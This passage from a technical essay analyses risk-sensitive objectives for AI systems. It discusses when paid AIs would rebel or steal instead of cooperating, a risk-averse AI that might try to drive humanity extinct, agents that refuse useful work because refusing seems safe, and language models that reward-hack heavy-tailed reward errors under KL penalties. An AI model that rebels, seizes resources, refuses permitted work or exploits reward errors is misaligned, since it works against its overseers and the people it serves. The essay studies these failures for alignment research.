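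The margin is thin, and an offer of $390 would reverse the choice, but Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum. The reply depends more on the AI being able to receive and spend its money during the catastrophe. If it can't, the AI compares 20 percent with 10 percent and rebels.

The same condition determines whether the AI follows risky instructions. If it is 90 percent sure it could spend its payment in a catastrophe, it tolerates instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 10. An instruction might multiply a tiny risk by more than 1,000, and the AI would then have to be 99.9 percent sure. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining exponential utility with unconstrained welfare maximization, and prefers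 AIs whose goal is to follow instructions within fixed rules.

Lowering κ to 0.000001 per dollar also helps, because the test gamble is then worth about $13,700, close to its mean. But the payment needed to prevent rebellion rises from $394 to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day by Forethought's calculation. If κ is instead above about 0.07 per dollar, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

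### When every action is intolerable

Suppose an agent runs a power grid, and every action, including switching itself off, could lead to a blackout. If a blackout has a utility of 0, a pure worst-case agent values every action at 0, so it has no reason to prefer a 1 percent chance of a blackout to a 90 percent chance. Breakdown in linear control also removes any reason to prefer one action to another when losses have no limit. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice.

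With bounded losses, a finite κ avoids the tie. At κ = 2, with a utility of 1 for keeping the power on, the two actions are worth 0.969 and 0.045. But the agent may still refuse useful work if it believes that refusing is completely safe. Forethought's AI, with κ = 0.01 per paperclip, would choose a guaranteed nothing over a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips if the gamble carried a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. This reason for refusing disappears if doing nothing carries a similar risk, so the agent needs to estimate the dangers of inaction as carefully as those of action.

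When every action looks worthless, Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor to choose. This is better than an arbitrary choice as long as the mentor is available in time and knows what to do. If the situation is also new to the mentor, the theorem guarantees only that the agent didn't make the choice itself.

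## What KL penalties do and do not protect against in language-model training

Most developers of language models already use a relative-entropy term in training, but with a positive β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to score well on this learned reward r, usually with the objective

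E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a copy from before this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026. Its purpose is to prevent over-optimization, where a model learns to produce nonsense that scores well. (Papers in this field usually write β for the penalty weight, so a β of 0.05 in them is a β of 20 here.)

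The penalty applies to the model's own choices, so it doesn't make the model pessimistic about the world. The adversary behind it changes rewards, and only within limits. Write r = v + x, where v is a response's true value and x is the reward model's error. By the condition that Brekelmans and colleagues derive, the penalty covers this error only if E_π₀[exp(βx)] is at most 1. An error that averages zero under π₀ breaks this limit unless it is always zero, but a weaker guarantee still holds:

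E_π[v] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) − (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βx)].

For a Gaussian error with variance σ², the last term is βσ²/2. If large positive errors are common enough to make the expectation infinite, the guarantee gives no useful bound.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach arbitrarily high measured reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence with no gain in true value. The worst case over a KL ball can be infinite for a similar reason, because nature can move a tiny probability onto enormous losses. Here the model in training moves the probability, and it moves it onto responses whose measured reward far exceeds their true value.

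Suppose the error in measured reward exceeds s with probability 1/s³ under π₀ and is independent of true value, v. A model that produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand responses raises its average measured reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of at most 0.021 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is again about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If v is Gaussian under π₀, a divergence that small can raise its mean by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

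The theorem requires the measured reward r to have a finite mean under π₀ and a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. Each action must also have only one possible result, and the reward must depend only on the final state. Both hold in RLHF, where an action adds a token to the text and the reward model scores the finished response. The true value v must have a light tail to stay near its original level, but it need not be independent of the error. Under these conditions, the best value of the penalized objective, (1/β) log E_π₀[exp(βr)], is infinite at every positive β, so a heavier penalty doesn't help.

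The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which could allow true value to rise too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence near a fixed target. Once the measured reward is large, they argue, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good. They support this with an informal model rather than a proof.

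With thin tails and independent errors, the penalty works much better. Let v and x be independent Gaussians with unit variance. At β = 2, the best policy raises the measured reward by 4 at a divergence of 4 nats, and half of the gain is real. True value keeps rising as β grows. (The theorem that Kwa and colleagues state for this case appears to allow exponential tails, but the objective then becomes infinite at a finite β, so the result needs thinner tails.)

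Independence matters as much as the tails do. In an example from their paper, v is a standard Gaussian, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when v is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But if a developer keeps only responses above a higher and higher measured reward, their average quality never gets past about 1, because mediocre responses with lucky errors far outnumber excellent ones. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is 1, because a response with v near 1 needs the least luck.)

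### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, although this was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

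These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and thin-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are thin-tailed. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls as a model optimizes a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked.

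A developer can rule out infinite rewards by capping them, but the cap may introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

The penalty also weakens if the reference model changes. If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, ten rounds at β = 2 tilt the original model as much as one round at β = 20. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes this argument for image-generating models and warns that the accumulated tilt can increase reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward. Keeping the model close to the original weakens the optimization, but this doesn't repair an unreliable reward, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

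### Replacing KL with χ²

A χ² penalty penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than a KL penalty does. In the example with tail probability 1/s³, a policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand responses has a χ² divergence of about 500,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.021 nats. Aiming for rarer errors increases the χ² divergence further. As with a χ² ball of models, this protection requires the error to have finite variance.

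Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a χ² penalty for a different problem. They assume that rewards are bounded, but that the developer has a fixed set of human comparisons, which may say little about some responses. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

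r(y) = (1/β) log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant

for each response y to a given prompt. It therefore treats the logarithm as the reward and adjusts π until these rewards fit people's choices. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL one.

The combined penalty limits how much more likely training can make a response. If rewards range from 0 to R, training with a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(βR), while training with the combined penalty can multiply it by only about 1 + βR. At β = 20 and R = 1, these factors are about 485 million and 21.

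In an example adapted from theirs, the reference model gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 0.005. All other responses are worth 0. If the comparisons include neither rare response, the learned reward may swap their values. At β = 20, DPO then gives the worthless rare response 99.5 percent of the time, for an average value of 0.002, while χPO gives it 5 percent of the time, for an average of 0.47. DPO does best at a β of about 4.5, where it averages 0.42.

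Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy π* that the comparisons cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the average of π*/π₀ under π*. This average is 2 for always giving the decent response and 200 for always giving the best one. The proof assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend on the difference in their rewards. They also show that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be cyclic.

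They tested both methods on summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a Pythia model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline, over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
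| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The large gaps appear when the penalty is very light or training goes on too long. χPO therefore makes a badly tuned run much less harmful. Huang and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show that χPO beats well-tuned DPO.

### Distrusting the preference data

A negative β arises when the developer distrusts the comparisons themselves. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) minimizes the worst average DPO loss over distributions in a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball around the data. With a KL ball, the worst-case distribution weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/λ), so training concentrates on the comparisons the model fits worst. This helps if those comparisons come from a group of users who will be more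 common after deployment.

The method can do harm when comparisons fit badly because they are mislabelled. Suppose 95 percent of comparisons have a loss of 0.2, and the other 5 percent are mislabelled and have a loss of 3. With a KL radius of 0.1 nats, the worst-case reweighting raises the weight of the mislabelled comparisons from 5 to 17 percent. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the method's limitations, along with a loss of average performance from excessive caution.

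Other versions restrict what nature can change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total-variation ball to protect against a change in the prompts that users send. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the labels as unreliable, because more data won't remove the noise in human preferences. It puts a χ² ball around the probability that people prefer one response to the other. If this probability is 0.95 and the model already favours the popular response, a radius of 0.01 lets nature lower it to 0.92. Because the ball covers only this probability, a mislabelled comparison can't gain weight at the expense of the others.

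*TPO* (2026) covers shifts between groups of users as well as shifts in prompts and labels within each group. Its uncertainty sets are rectangular within a group, so the worst case combines the worst labels for each prompt, chosen separately, and then the worst mix of prompts. This makes the calculation manageable but can make the result overcautious, as it can in Markov decision processes.

None of these sets covers a flaw that all the annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers, unless the developer makes the set large enough to include reversals of their choices. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable of the possible true rewards. It reports better worst-case performance and stability than earlier methods such as ORPO, across several environments.

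### Training for the best sample

Some recent methods use the exponential formula with the opposite sign from a cautious agent. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train models to maximize

(1/β) log E_π[exp(βr)], with β > 0.

The expectation is under the model's own policy π instead of the baseline q. The formula therefore values the model's answers optimistically, giving extra weight to the better ones. Ordinary training makes a model's first answer more accurate but its answers less varied, so that many attempts at a hard problem all fail in the same way. Jiang and colleagues want to counteract this loss of variety.

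Their method, RS-GRPO, shifts training towards hard questions by changing one step of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, GRPO gives a correct answer a weight of 0.9, while RS-GRPO at β = 2 gives it 1.75. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, RS-GRPO shrinks the weight of a wrong answer from −0.9 to −0.43.

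They trained five models from the Qwen and Llama families and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. The averages for three of the models were:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
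| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

Jiang and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 4 points in pass@32. The gains aren't unique to the exponential objective, since another method reached 51.0 percent on pass@32 with the 7B model, though with a lower pass@1. Given several hundred attempts per problem, two of the five trained models did no better than before reinforcement learning. With β above 2, models solved more of the training problems, but their average reward grew more slowly.

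*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses the same kind of objective to train a model while it searches for a solution to a single problem, where only the best result matters. A β that is too large makes early training unstable, and one that is too small provides little signal later, when improvements become tiny. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), the method chooses a new β for each group of attempts so that the tilted weights have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Weighting the better half of the group equally and dropping the rest would give the same divergence. This fixes the KL radius instead of the penalty, so the weights don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

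Researchers disagree about whether the benefit comes from optimism. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a large β may discourage a model from exploring promising directions that still score badly, and adds a separate curiosity bonus. *RiskPO* (2025) credits risk-averse objectives with improving reasoning. The two views could be compatible, because an objective that emphasizes the worst results across many questions also gives more weight to hard questions.

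How RS-GRPO affects learning from reward errors appears to be an open question. Jiang and colleagues measure accuracy, variety and entropy on problems where a program can check the final answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of its answers. GRPO gives each accepted answer a weight of 0.99, while RS-GRPO at β = 2 gives it 2.97, so RS-GRPO reinforces these wrong answers three times as strongly.

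The risk is greater when a learned reward model replaces the checker. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a simpler method, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This is optimal if the scores are right, but with a poor reward model it tends to select the responses whose scores are most inflated. The paper's remedy is to choose among the samples pessimistically.
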